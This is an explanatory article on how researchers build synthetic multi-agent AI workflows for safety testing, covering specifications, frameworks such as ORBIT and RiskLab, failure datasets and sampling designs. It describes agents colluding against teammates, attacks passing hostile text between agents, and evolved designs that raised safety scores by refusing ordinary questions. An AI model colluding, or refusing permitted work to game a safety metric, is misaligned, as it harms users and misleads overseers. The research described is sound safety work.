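# Generating synthetic multi-agent workflows at scale for safety research: design, realism and limits

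## What synthetic multi-agent workflows are and why researchers generate them

A synthetic multi-agent workflow is a team of AI agents, or a record of such a team at work, that researchers invented to study. In this field, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It observes the state of its task, picks an action, carries it out and reasons about the result before picking the next one. A multi-agent workflow has two or more agents that pass messages, work or shared state to one another to complete a task. Safety researchers generate synthetic workflows in large numbers because teams of agents can fail in ways that tests of single agents miss, and records of real teams are mostly unavailable.

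Businesses are adopting agents faster than they are learning to govern them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them.

Researchers use the word "agent" in different ways. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo et al., 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that some authors apply it to a single model with a tool, others to whole systems with planners, critics and layers of memory. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026), a review of the security of multi-agent systems, offers a usable test for teams. There must be at least two participants that can be addressed separately, and the output of one must be able to affect another. They may all run on the same underlying model. A single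 agent that drafts, criticises and redrafts its own answer does not qualify, however many steps it takes.

### A refund workflow

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with three agents. A triage agent reads each customer's message and forwards refund requests with a short summary. A refund agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy and drafts a refund. A reviewer reads the draft and either rejects it or releases the payment.

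The topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Researchers draw it as a directed graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow for each permitted route. Here the arrows run from the triage agent to the refund agent to the reviewer, so the topology is a chain. It would be a star if one coordinator handed out the work and collected the answers, and a mesh if all three agents could message one another. A full specification would also include what each agent remembers, when it acts, and its goal.

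The agents act on an environment, which includes the order database, the policy document and the payment tool. A scenario consists of one task in that environment and a rule for judging the outcome. In one scenario, a customer wants $120 back for a broken coffee grinder, the database shows that it arrived 45 days ago, and the policy allows refunds for 30 days, so the rule is that no money may leave the account. A run is one execution of the workflow on a scenario, and a trace is the record of the run's messages and actions. Two runs of the same scenario can produce different traces because a language model does not always give the same answer to the same input.

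Suppose the triage agent's summary calls the purchase "recent" but omits the date. The refund agent relies on the summary and skips the lookup. The reviewer sees nothing wrong in the draft and releases the money. A simple check of the account catches this failure. Subtler questions, such as whether the refund agent misled the reviewer, require reading the trace. Researchers often give that job to a judge, a language model that assigns traces labels such as "safe" or "harmful". Researchers can also cause the failure deliberately by deleting the date from the summary partway through a run. This is called an injected failure, and it is useful because researchers know from the start where it occurs and what type it is.

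### Three meanings of "synthetic"

Papers use the word for three different things, and the difference decides what a result can show.

One kind is an invented system that somebody runs. The refund team would be an example if researchers built it, gave it working tools and ran it. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built a framework for such experiments. They took existing single-agent tests in coding, web browsing, desktop work and customer service, divided the work among several agents, and ran the teams in containers, which are isolated computing environments. No company deployed these teams, but the models did produce every message and the tools did execute. The weakness is the software around the models. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) argues that security benchmarks typically put a real model inside software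 that the researchers wrote themselves, so the failures may come from that software and not occur in any deployed product.

"Synthetic" can also describe the environment or the task. The shop's customers and orders may be fictional, and the payment tool may be a stub that returns a canned reply or a second language model that makes up a plausible one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts environments by fidelity, meaning how closely they behave like the real thing, from prerecorded logs through imitated tools, sandboxes and containers to live websites. A real system can also run in an invented environment. For example, a company could test its own refund agents on imaginary customers.

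A model can also write a trace without any workflow being run. No refund team exists, and the model writes the customer's message, the agents' replies and the database's answers. *JANUS* (2026) describes a pipeline in which several models prepare an instruction, a set of tool descriptions and a grading criterion, and another model then simulates the whole sequence "without executing real tools". The pipeline keeps only sequences that match the intended risk. (Because the simulation still proceeds step by step, it is hard to distinguish clearly from an imitated environment.) *AgentDoG2* (2026) starts from real, harmless workflows, and the researchers write risks into them before simulating how an agent responds. They do this because long traces written from scratch lose realism, and adding many new risks and tools to live sandboxes takes a lot of resources. The simulated traces still easily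 break the rules of execution. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes the same trade-off in training data for language models, where exploring real environments yields authentic records but takes many resources, while simulation takes fewer but its records may contain extensive hallucination.

Written traces are suited to training and testing a detector, a model that reads traces and flags the dangerous ones, but they cannot show how often a team of agents fails. In the pipeline behind *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), for example, the researchers decide in advance whether each trace will end safely or unsafely, so the share of unsafe endings reflects their plan.

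### Why production records are not enough

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a tool developed at Amazon to work out why an agent gave a customer bad advice. The researchers built it on an in-house system whose conversations they could not disclose, so their published evaluation uses 75 simulated traces, 60 with a known fault and 15 without. As a compromise, *HINTBench* (2026) combines fully synthetic traces with cases reconstructed from patterns seen in safety audits of office agents, and releases none of the internal logs.

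Even if every company shared its records, failures would still be rare. If the refund team wrongly paid out once in 10,000 requests, a researcher who wanted a hundred examples would have to search about a million records. Some kinds of failure are also more common than others, so *AgentDoG 1.5* balances its data. Otherwise, a few frequent patterns would dominate training and leave the detector poor at spotting rare ones.

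Real traces also come without labels showing what caused a failure. In the refund case, the fault could lie with the triage agent that dropped the date, the refund agent that skipped the lookup, or the reviewer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as reasonable, because people differ on what the agents should have done. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people with experience of building these systems labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed traces over three rounds. Their first-round agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Automatic methods did worse in a 2025 test described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). On Who&When, a dataset of expert-labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems, the best method found the responsible agent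 in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Models have improved since, but a better model does not settle a question on which experts disagree. Injecting faults avoids much of this difficulty because the label is known before the run, but it only covers faults that somebody thought to inject.

The obstacle that matters most for safety research, in my reader's terms the scientific one, is control.

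Suppose the shop wants to know whether a star topology would have prevented the grinder refund. Its records cannot show this, because the shop never ran a star, and a competitor that did also has different customers, policies and models. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that most methods infer the cause of a failure from the trace alone, which does not show that changing the suspected step would have changed the outcome. To show that, researchers need a run they can alter and replay, which is difficult when the original run moved real money. In *ORBIT*, an experiment consists of one choice in each of six layers, such as the agents' setup, the attack and the defence, so a researcher can change the defence and keep everything else the same.

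Real records are still useful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises developers to derive their first list of failure types from traces of the system they operate. This is sound advice, but researchers who don't operate such a system have fewer records to work with. Among the public datasets that Wang and colleagues list, the one they describe as real-world sessions, SWE-chat, covers single coding agents.

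### What the numbers count

Researchers report the size of synthetic workflow collections in different units. For the refund team, three topologies, two memory settings and two choices of model for the reviewer give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations. Running each configuration five times on each of fifty scenarios gives 12 × 50 × 5 = 3,000 runs, with one trace per run, all from one refund team at one shop. A project that generated 3,000 different teams and ran each of them once would also have 3,000 traces. Those traces would show a good deal about variety among teams but almost nothing about how reliably any one team behaves.

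Published figures mix the units in the same way:

| Collection | Size | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | 5 scenario families; 2,680 listed tasks and 3 generated environments; about 90 conditions tested | Hagag and colleagues |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 349 environments; 2,000 test cases | Li and colleagues |
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks; 629 security test cases | Li and colleagues |
| MP-Bench | 289 hand-labelled traces | *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* |
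| Aegis | 9,500 automatically generated instances | *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* |

AgentDojo has more than six security cases for every task, so many of its 629 cases are related. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), Who&When draws on 127 systems but holds only 184 labelled failures, so it has few examples from each system. Aegis is over thirty times the size of MP-Bench, whose makers chose careful annotation over scale and doubt that automatic pipelines can label complicated failures reliably. Even the line between a system and a configuration is a convention. The refund team rewired as a star could count as a second system or as a variant of the first, so a project that wants a larger number can choose the label that gives it.

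### What existing evaluations leave out

Yang and colleagues collected 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and found 44 whose main contribution is evaluation. They identified four gaps in what these 44 works vary, measure and report.

Many evaluations show that a team of agents failed but don't test whether working as a team contributed to the failure. The natural way to test this for the refund failure is to give one agent the whole job and see whether it still pays the refund. Of 21 works on failures that can be tested this way, six make the comparison. Other failures, such as collusion between the refund agent and the reviewer, need at least two parties, so the researcher should keep the team and change the relationship under study. Of 36 works on failures of this second kind, 12 do so. Some works fall into both groups.

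Measurement is the second gap. Thirteen of the 44 works compute an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attack reached its aim, but they count different events over different units. If a false claim gets past the triage agent but the reviewer stops it, the attack can count as a success under one definition and a failure under another. This choice can greatly change the reported rate. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites a web-agent benchmark with a success rate of up to 85.7% at an intermediate stage and 16.7% end to end. Recording full traces does not establish what caused an outcome either. Twenty works record them, but only one of those reconstructs which event depended on which.

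The third gap concerns reuse. Thirty-nine works compare conditions within their own benchmark, but other researchers may not be able to change one part or add a new one. Hagag and colleagues describe the effect on research into defences, where most studies test a single mechanism against a single type of attack in an environment built for that study, so nobody can compare the results.

Of the 44 works, 42 fix the team's membership before the run starts, and the other two let agents create new agents only within limits. A deployed refund workflow, however, might have to interact with a courier company's agent that it has not interacted with before. A larger collection of synthetic workflows does not fix this by itself, because when one research team invents every participant, none of them is independently managed.

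Two broader surveys from outside the multi-agent literature found the same shortages. Shahriar and colleagues examined 25 benchmark papers on threats to agents. Fourteen tested hostile content returned by tools, but none tested the messages between agents. Nine were limited by simulated tool execution. Li and colleagues found more coverage of interaction among agents, which drove nine of their 40 safety benchmarks, but only five of the 40 used containers or live systems. The surveys cover different papers and classify them differently, so the counts do not conflict as much as they seem to. Real execution appears to matter, since one benchmark that Shahriar and colleagues describe exposed 32 kinds of failure with real tools and 16 in simulation.

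Some of the shortage comes from incomplete reporting. Of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, 38 report the topology, 32 give information about the models, and 18 state exactly how many agents took part. Without those details, another laboratory cannot rebuild the system, let alone change one thing about it.

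## Describing a system: agents, connections, memory and goals

To change one thing about a team of agents and keep everything else the same, a researcher first has to write the whole team down. A specification that allows this has five parts, S = (A, E, M, T, G). A is the set of agents, each with a role, a model, instructions and tools. E is the set of arrows in the topology. M is the memory rule, which fixes what each agent can see of its own and others' earlier activity. T is the turn order, including the condition that ends the run, and G gives each agent a goal. For the refund team, the parts could be:

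| Part | Refund team |
|---|---|
| Agents | Triage agent (no tools); refund agent (order database, policy document); reviewer (payment tool). All run on the same model, with instructions for their roles |
| Connections | triage → refund, refund → reviewer |
| Memory | Each agent sees its own actions and the messages sent to it, and nothing else |
| Turn order | Triage, refund, reviewer; the run ends when the reviewer pays or rejects |
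| Goals | All three: pay every refund that the policy allows, and no others |

Describing connections and memory separately distinguishes two fixes that could both be called "better communication". Adding a connection from the reviewer back to the refund agent would let the reviewer ask when the coffee grinder arrived. Changing the memory rule, without adding a connection, would let the reviewer see the refund agent's tool calls and notice that it never looked up the order.

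Researchers do not agree on which parts make up a multi-agent system. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, list four: the agents, their environment, the communication topology and a policy for coordinating the work. They treat memory as part of each agent. *AutoRAS* (2026) argues that a static graph of agents is not enough. It adds a function that combines the agents' outputs, such as a vote, and a set of behaviours, such as filtering.

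*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes a system using eight parts and separates the shape of a topology from its control. For example, the coordinator of a star may decide who acts next, or the outer agents may decide when to write to the centre, and the arrows between them are the same in both cases. Akhbari also counts something as an agent only if it has private memory that lasts across its turns. By that definition, a reviewer that starts afresh with every draft is a tool, and the refund team has two agents.

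### ORBIT's layers and memory settings

ORBIT, the framework that Hagag and colleagues built, divides an experiment into six layers:

- **Setup** holds most of the specification: the agents, the directed graph and the memory rule. A researcher can use a ready-made star, chain, mesh or flat layout, or draw another graph.
- **Scenario** supplies the task and the environment.
- **Attack** sets the kind of attack, how much the attacker knows, how many agents it controls, when it acts and what counts as success.
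- **Defence** sets which safeguards run, when they run and how much of the system they cover. Researchers can combine several.
- **Execution** sets the turn order. ORBIT runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, whose standard agent loop finishes an agent's whole job before returning control. ORBIT returns control after every tool call, so agents can take turns and an attack can arrive halfway through a task.
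- **Evaluation** turns the finished logs into scores.

Goals come partly from the scenario and partly from the attack, rather than from a separate layer. A collusion attack gives some agents a goal that the others do not share.

The memory rule consists of six switches, which the researcher sets for each agent.

| What the agent can see | Default | Effect in the refund team when on |
|---|---|---|
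| The user's original goal | On | The refund agent sees the customer's request as well as the summary |
| Its own past actions | Off | The refund agent knows whether it has already looked up the order |
| Its own past reasoning | Off | The refund agent can pick up its line of thought from the previous turn |
| Other agents' past actions | Off | The reviewer can see that there was no lookup |
| Other agents' past reasoning | Off | The reviewer can see why the refund agent thought a lookup unnecessary |
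| Accumulated instructions | Off | An agent still sees the coordinator's earlier guidance |

By default, agents see little history. An agent that cannot see its own past actions starts each turn without a record of the last one, and Akhbari might not call it an agent at all. The setting that shows agents one another's actions is their main means of coordination, but it also lets hostile text pass from one agent to the next. Even when these histories are visible, ORBIT cuts the tool results in them to 240 characters, so an order date deep inside a long database record could still be missing.

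### RiskLab's parameters

*RISKLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system using five parameters: topology, environment, protocol, agents and task. The toolkit has no separate attack or defence layer because it was built to study harms that arise from ordinary interaction, such as sellers drifting towards high prices. It also has no separate parameter for memory, although each agent has a "local view" of the system.

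A main experimental variable in RiskLab is the protocol, which sets who speaks, when, and who hears it. RiskLab has four built-in protocols: a sequential handoff, a discussion that everybody hears, a market in which agents post prices, and a queue for a scarce resource. Under any protocol, messages travel only along the graph's arrows, so a broadcast from one seller does not reach another if there is no arrow from the first to the second.

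Each RiskLab agent also has an objective field, which can be set to selfish, cooperative or system. In one sample configuration, three selfish sellers with a production cost of 10 compete for ten rounds at prices between 10 and 100, and RiskLab repeats the experiment five times. To test whether selfishness raises prices, a researcher changes one word in each seller's entry, and RiskLab rewrites the matching sentence in the seller's prompt. ORBIT offers finer control over memory than RiskLab but less direct control over incentives. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, separates agent and system objectives in its formal definition, with one utility function for each agent and another for the system as a whole.

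### Shared, separate and conflicting goals

The refund agents all share one goal, and so do many of ORBIT's teams.

Agents can also have separate goals in a shared workspace. In ORBIT's multi-issue coding scenario, several agents work on the same copy of a software project and each fixes a different bug. Their goals do not conflict, but one agent's edit can still break another agent's repair.

Goals can conflict when agents divide something scarce. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced two such allocation problems, which ORBIT also uses. In one, hospital departments with limited supplies schedule patients, and in the other, software developers claim tickets from a shared list. Both are distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent controls some of the decisions, every combination of decisions has a known reward, and the team's objective is the sum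 of the rewards.

Suppose three refund agents must each take one of three cases, with these rewards:

| | Lost parcel | Broken grinder | Disputed invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The best of the six possible allocations gives the grinder to agent 1, the invoice to agent 2 and the parcel to agent 3, for a total of 5 + 3 + 7 = 15. If agents 1 and 2 collude to take the parcel and the grinder, they earn 6 each, agent 3 earns 1 and the total falls to 13. Hagag and colleagues measure this loss as regret, which is the difference between the best and actual totals divided by the best total. In this example, regret is (15 − 13) / 15, or about 0.13.

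ORBIT does not need a language model to judge the outcome. For the ticket problem, it finds the best allocation exactly with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems that avoids listing every possibility. For the hospital problem, it measures regret against an upper bound on the reward. The agents may be unable to reach that bound, so regret can overstate the loss.

Regret does not reveal the cause of a loss, because honest agents that coordinate badly also score above zero. To look for favouritism, Hagag and colleagues compute coalition advantage, the colluding agents' average reward minus everyone else's. In the example it is 6 − 1 = 5. At the best allocation it is 4 − 7 = −3, so the right comparison is with the same team when it is not colluding, and not with zero. (Nakamura and colleagues use the same name for a gap in regret per agent, so readers should not compare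 the two papers' figures directly.)

Agents may be only partly disloyal. Nakamura and colleagues represent this with a weight λ between 0 and 1, so that a colluding agent maximises (1 − λ) × the team's reward + λ × the coalition's reward. In the example, the coalition gets 8 of the team's 15 points at the best allocation, so that allocation is worth 15 − 7λ to coalition members. If they take the two good cases, the coalition gets 12 of the team's 13 points, which is worth 13 − λ to them. Colluding is better for them when λ is above one third.

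Researchers cannot set λ inside a language model, though. They write a prompt, and the agents' behaviour may imply a different weight from the intended one. Nakamura and colleagues call it unprompted collusion when the intended weight is zero and the implied weight is positive. The goals in a specification therefore record the agents' instructions, and the agents may pursue something else.

Exact regret is also limited because it depends on known rewards and a single round of decisions, which leaves out delayed consequences and most uses of memory in long tasks.

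### How large the design space is

Each ordered pair of agents either has an arrow or does not, so n agents with distinct roles can form 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ directed graphs. There are 2⁶ = 64 graphs for three agents, 2¹² = 4,096 for four and about a million for five. Not all of them make sense. For the refund team, only 40 of the 64 contain a route from the triage agent to the reviewer.

ORBIT's six memory switches have 2⁶ = 64 settings if all agents share the same setting. With four models to choose from, three agents give 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 systems, or 819,200 runs at 50 runs each. Hagag and colleagues paid an average of $40.76 and used 2.5 hours of machine time for 50 runs of their multi-issue coding task with a monitor. At that rate, the full set would take roughly 41,000 machine-hours and cost about $668,000, compared with about $8,000 for their entire project.

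A refund task would probably be cheaper than a coding task. But these figures are for a single task family, with the attack and defence held fixed. If each agent can have its own memory setting and model, as ORBIT permits, the number of systems rises to 2³⁰, or just over a billion.

### Choosing which systems to run

Researchers have to pick a small part of this space, which is difficult because the effect of one setting can depend on another. For example, the refund team's reviewer can catch the mistake only if it has access to both the order database, which shows when the grinder arrived, and the policy document, which gives the time limit for refunds.

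Changing one factor at a time from a baseline requires the fewest runs and gives clean comparisons. Hagag and colleagues did this in their experiments. In the refund team, however, adding either the database or the policy alone does nothing, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the reviewer's access does not matter. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) raises the same objection in a study of four components of a coding agent.

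A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen settings, so it would show that the reviewer needs both. The number of combinations grows so fast that researchers can run a full design on only a small part of the possible settings. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crossed six factors, four with two levels and two with three, for 144 runs. It ran each combination once, so there is no direct way to tell a complicated interaction from the model's ordinary variation between runs.

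The effect of an architecture can depend heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations across five architectures, three model families and six benchmarks, keeping prompts, tools and computing budget the same. Multi-agent performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's on a financial task that divides easily to 70% worse on step-by-step planning. Results from either task alone would have been misleading about which architecture to use for the other.

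An apparent interaction between features can be a false alarm. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. One feature raised the quality score by 0.29 on its own, but by only about 0.06 when a second feature was already on. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this overlap. However, this was the only one of eleven interactions whose confidence interval excluded zero, which could easily happen by chance, and it shrank when two other models did the judging.

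*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators* used a fractional design with eight carefully chosen combinations out of 16. This design separates each component's own effect from every two-way interaction, but it can't distinguish some of the two-way interactions from one another.

Stratified sampling divides the space into groups and draws systems from each. Only one of the 64 three-agent graphs is a full mesh, so a random draw of ten graphs would include it less than one time in six. If chains, stars and meshes are separate groups, the sample will include all three. The researcher must then weight the results so that the single mesh doesn't count as much as a whole group of other graphs. Interactions between settings that weren't used to define the groups will still appear in the sample only by chance.

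Pairwise coverage, a method from software testing, uses a small set of configurations in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. *FairSense* (2025) gives an example in which 12 configurations cover ten on/off settings, instead of all 1,024. If each possible arrow and each memory switch counts as an on/off setting, about a dozen configurations would cover every pair in the refund team's 16,384 systems. The researcher would still have to exclude graphs that cannot deliver the work.

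This would catch the reviewer's problem, since some configuration would include both the database and the policy. It is not guaranteed to catch failures that need three or more settings at once. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, tried the method on 41 deliberately faulty versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance module. Pairwise tests found 53% of the faults, and finding all of them took combinations of up to five settings. Failure reports from ordinary software suggest that testers can stop soon after five. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports in *Our Research Program* that nearly all failures involve six variables or fewer.

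The same limit may not hold for language-model agents. Ordinary software usually fails every time the triggering combination occurs, while an agent may fail in one run out of twenty, so testing a combination once proves little. A failed run also contains many pairs of settings, any of which could be responsible. Covering designs are therefore useful for finding failures, but a factorial design over a smaller part of the design space is better for measuring how much a setting matters.

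### What a fixed specification leaves out

All of these designs assume that the system keeps its structure throughout a run. Akhbari lists ways that structure might change: agents can create or retire other agents, gain or lose permissions, and replace the rule that decides who acts next. RiskLab can partly represent such changes. For example, a researcher can schedule the removal of an arrow at round five. But the researcher writes that schedule in advance, whereas a deployed agent might stop talking to another agent because of something that agent did.

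When memory lasts from one run to the next, the runs may not be repetitions of the same experiment. For example, a refund agent that keeps notes on past customers may behave differently on its fiftieth run than on its first. ORBIT also assumes that agents take turns and exchange separate messages, which excludes systems that communicate continuously or learn their own protocol.

If the triage agent can create a second refund agent whenever the queue gets long, the number of agents depends on what happens during the run, so there is also no fixed n for counting the graphs.

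## Generating many systems and counting how many are different

Researchers can write a handful of specifications by hand, but they need a procedure to generate several hundred systems. They use four main procedures, and each biases the collection differently.

| Route | Input | Output | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a benchmark | Tasks written for one agent | A team for each task, or several tasks in one workspace | The tasks never needed a team |
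| Generating from parameters | A set of rules and a range for each number | Problems with a computable best answer | The rules are narrow |
| Automatic design | A task and a way of scoring teams | Teams that an algorithm wrote or selected | The generating model's habits, and selection for task performance |
| Varying seed workflows | Existing workflows and a list of changes | Several altered copies of each | The copies resemble the seeds and share their subjects |

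### Adapting single-agent benchmarks

Tests for single agents are plentiful and come with working environments. To build ORBIT's teams, Hagag and colleagues often divided one agent's abilities. In the original browser test, a single agent clicks, types, scrolls and opens pages. ORBIT can give each action to a separate specialist and add a coordinator, which has no browser tools and must direct the specialists. The website and the request stay the same. The coordinator can instead work with one general-purpose helper, sending it the whole plan at once or one instruction at a time. In each of these three layouts, the coordinator's instructions can be exact or loose. The four specialists can also work without a coordinator, by taking turns or by delegating to one another. Each of the 100 harmful browser tasks therefore has eight versions, which gives 800 combinations but only 100 different tasks.

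ORBIT's multi-issue coding scenario puts several tasks in one workspace. Hagag and colleagues built it from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. They grouped bugs from the same version of the same project and ran tests to confirm that every bug was present. Each bug goes to a single agent or a whole team.

The bias comes from the original tasks, whose designers expected one agent to do the whole job. A divided team therefore has coordination problems that the task never required. An agent that can click but not type may fail for reasons that have little to do with real teams. Shared workspaces have the opposite weakness, because two agents fixing bugs in distant files may never interact. Hagag and colleagues say they used existing datasets for convenience and do not claim that the adapted tests measure what the originals measured. They also run every team on harmless tasks,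 since without this check a team that was merely incompetent could look safe.

### Generating systems from parameters

ORBIT's hospital and ticket-allocation problems come from a generator instead. For the ticket problem, the researcher sets the number of developers (2 to 10), the number of tickets, the pool of skills and the level of scarcity. A program then draws each developer's skills and working hours at random and inserts them into a standard prompt. One developer might be 60% suited to frontend work and 40% to backend work, with 40 hours available. The hospital problem works similarly, with 3 to 9 agents in one to three hospitals. The researcher sets the number of patients, the length of their treatment and the scarcity of supplies.

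This approach can generate an unlimited number of problems and score them exactly. But every problem follows the same rules. The ticket descriptions are accurate, the supplies are counted correctly, and no developer falls ill halfway through. Generating problems from a thousand random seeds thoroughly covers the cases these rules allow, but produces none that break them.

A generator can also produce problems in which the behaviour under study makes no difference. For example, developers gain nothing by colluding if there are enough good tickets for everyone. Hagag and colleagues found that colluding developers gained no measurable advantage with any model or topology they tested, so there was no advantage for the defences to prevent. The agents may be the cause, rather than the generated problems. Researchers could find out which by calculating, before running any agents, how much a coalition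 could gain in each problem.

### Letting an algorithm design the teams

A program built most of the teams in Who&When, the dataset of expert-labelled failures. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the program, CaptainAgent, questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of realistic research questions. For each question, CaptainAgent named a team of agents, wrote their prompts, gave them tools and repeatedly revised the team. The researchers kept only the final version of each team, and only if it failed to answer the question.

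GPT-4o was the model behind CaptainAgent and every agent in the generated teams, so the teams all reflect one model's choice of specialists and share its weaknesses. Their runs also last at most ten steps. The 127th system is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and some of its runs last more than 90 steps. The researchers discarded successful runs, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often any kind of team fails.

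The average number of failures per system is also misleading. If each of the 126 generated teams contributed one failure, the other 58 of the 184 came from Magentic-One, and that single system would account for nearly a third of the dataset.

#### AgentBreeder's evolutionary search

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, used an evolutionary search to produce whole populations of designs. They began with seven hand-written designs from earlier research, including a debate among models and a team with assigned roles. Two of the seven, chain-of-thought and self-refinement, are a single model reasoning or revising its own work, so they are not multi-agent systems in the sense used here. Each generation then went through these steps:

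1. Score every new design on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark.
2. Convert its name and code into a list of 12 numbers, and group designs with similar lists.
3. Within each group, keep the designs that no other design beats on one score without losing on the other.
4. Ask a language model to alter one of these designs or combine two of them, until there are ten new designs.

After 20 generations, a run has produced 200 designs from the original seven. The grouping step keeps an unusual design even if a more common type scores higher.

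Rosser and Foerster first searched for designs that were both capable and safe. The best of the original seven designs answered 40.8% of the safety benchmark's attack prompts safely. The designs they selected from three separate searches reached 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, an average relative improvement of 79.4%. The design that reached 86.0% scored 62.0 on reading comprehension, compared with 78.0 for the best original design, although they describe capability as maintained or improved.

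Rosser and Foerster found that designs could raise their safety scores by refusing any question outside their specialty. One such design gave safe answers 95.2% of the time but scored 49.6% on a test of helpfulness, compared with about 87% for most of the original designs. Rosser and Foerster excluded these designs when choosing the best, but a researcher who collected systems by safety score alone would gather many of them.

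Rosser and Foerster also searched for designs that were capable and unsafe. The most harmful one gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst original design. They suggest that scaffolding, the structure around a model, may be more likely to weaken its safety than to strengthen it. The evidence for this is weak because both figures have a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the intervals overlap. Measurements of the same design also varied widely between experiments. The role-assignment design answered safely only 18% of the time in the earlier experiment, which implies about 82% unsafe answers before any evolution, but it scored 46.4% for harm in the later one. This makes it hard to attribute the five-point increase to evolution.

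Common ancestry is a general problem with this route. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), each search makes 80 proposals from one initial program and selects among them by benchmark score. The 24 main searches therefore made 1,920 proposals, all descended from a few starting programs.

#### FlowMAS's learned generator

*FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to draw the workflow graph. The network starts with an almost empty graph, adds and connects ready-made units called operators, such as a model that writes code, and determines when the graph is finished. The finished workflow then attempts a task, and the reward is its score minus a penalty for the text it used.

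FlowMAS uses a generative flow network, which learns to produce each workflow with a probability proportional to its reward. If only two workflows were possible, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the network would learn to produce the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. An ordinary search, which looks for the workflow with the highest reward, would return only the first. Wang and colleagues add a bonus for partly built graphs that training has rarely visited.

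FlowMAS found an average of 81 executable topologies on three benchmarks, compared with 31 for ADAS, an earlier method in which a language model writes designs as code. Without the novelty bonus, FlowMAS found 68.

These graphs are still a selected sample, because workflows that perform badly or use a lot of text seldom appear. The reward also favours agents that contribute different information over redundant ones. In the refund team, a second reviewer that repeated the first one's check would count as redundant, although it might stop the wrong payment. FlowMAS also allows no loops, so the reviewer could not send a draft back for correction. Safety researchers need to study teams with repeated checks and teams with loops, as well as badly designed teams that somebody might deploy anyway.

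### Varying seed workflows

The last route is to change existing workflows in controlled ways. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) took 4,973 workflows with at least five steps from an existing benchmark. Each workflow is a plan, drawn as a graph of steps with arrows showing their order. The researchers compared the plans without running them.

A language model made each variant of a seed plan by deleting steps, merging steps or rewording their descriptions. The researchers had seen these changes during more than two years of running a Microsoft system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows. They applied each type of change to 10%, 30% and 50% of the steps, which gave nine variants per seed and 44,757 variants from 4,973 seeds.

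Models often fail to make exactly the requested change. On the first attempt, 17.7% of the deletions, 27.5% of the merges and 44.7% of the rewordings failed automatic checks on the number of changed steps. Kanda and colleagues sent the failures back for revision, with stronger models as a fallback, until only 225 failures remained. Counting changed steps can't show whether a reworded step kept its meaning, so the researchers also inspected 90 variants by hand and accepted 89.

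The variants inherit the subjects and size of their seeds. Two sources, the how-to site WikiHow and the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, supplied 86% of the seeds. Only 13 seeds have 20 or more steps, and at least half have six or fewer. A 10% deletion from a six-step plan can only remove one step in six or none, so the severity labels are less precise than the percentages suggest.

### Many runs and many systems

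A large collection of traces may cover very few systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of 10,796 traces from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. Every trace records one run of the same application, AI-Q, a research assistant that writes reports. The security part has 2,596 attacked runs without defences and 2,600 with them. The content-safety part has 2,200 of each, and the remaining 1,200 traces are a mix of attacked and harmless runs.

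This is a good design for learning how AI-Q responds to attacks and whether its defences help, but for questions about architecture, the sample includes only one system. Who&When is closer to the other extreme, with 127 systems and only one failure from almost every one.

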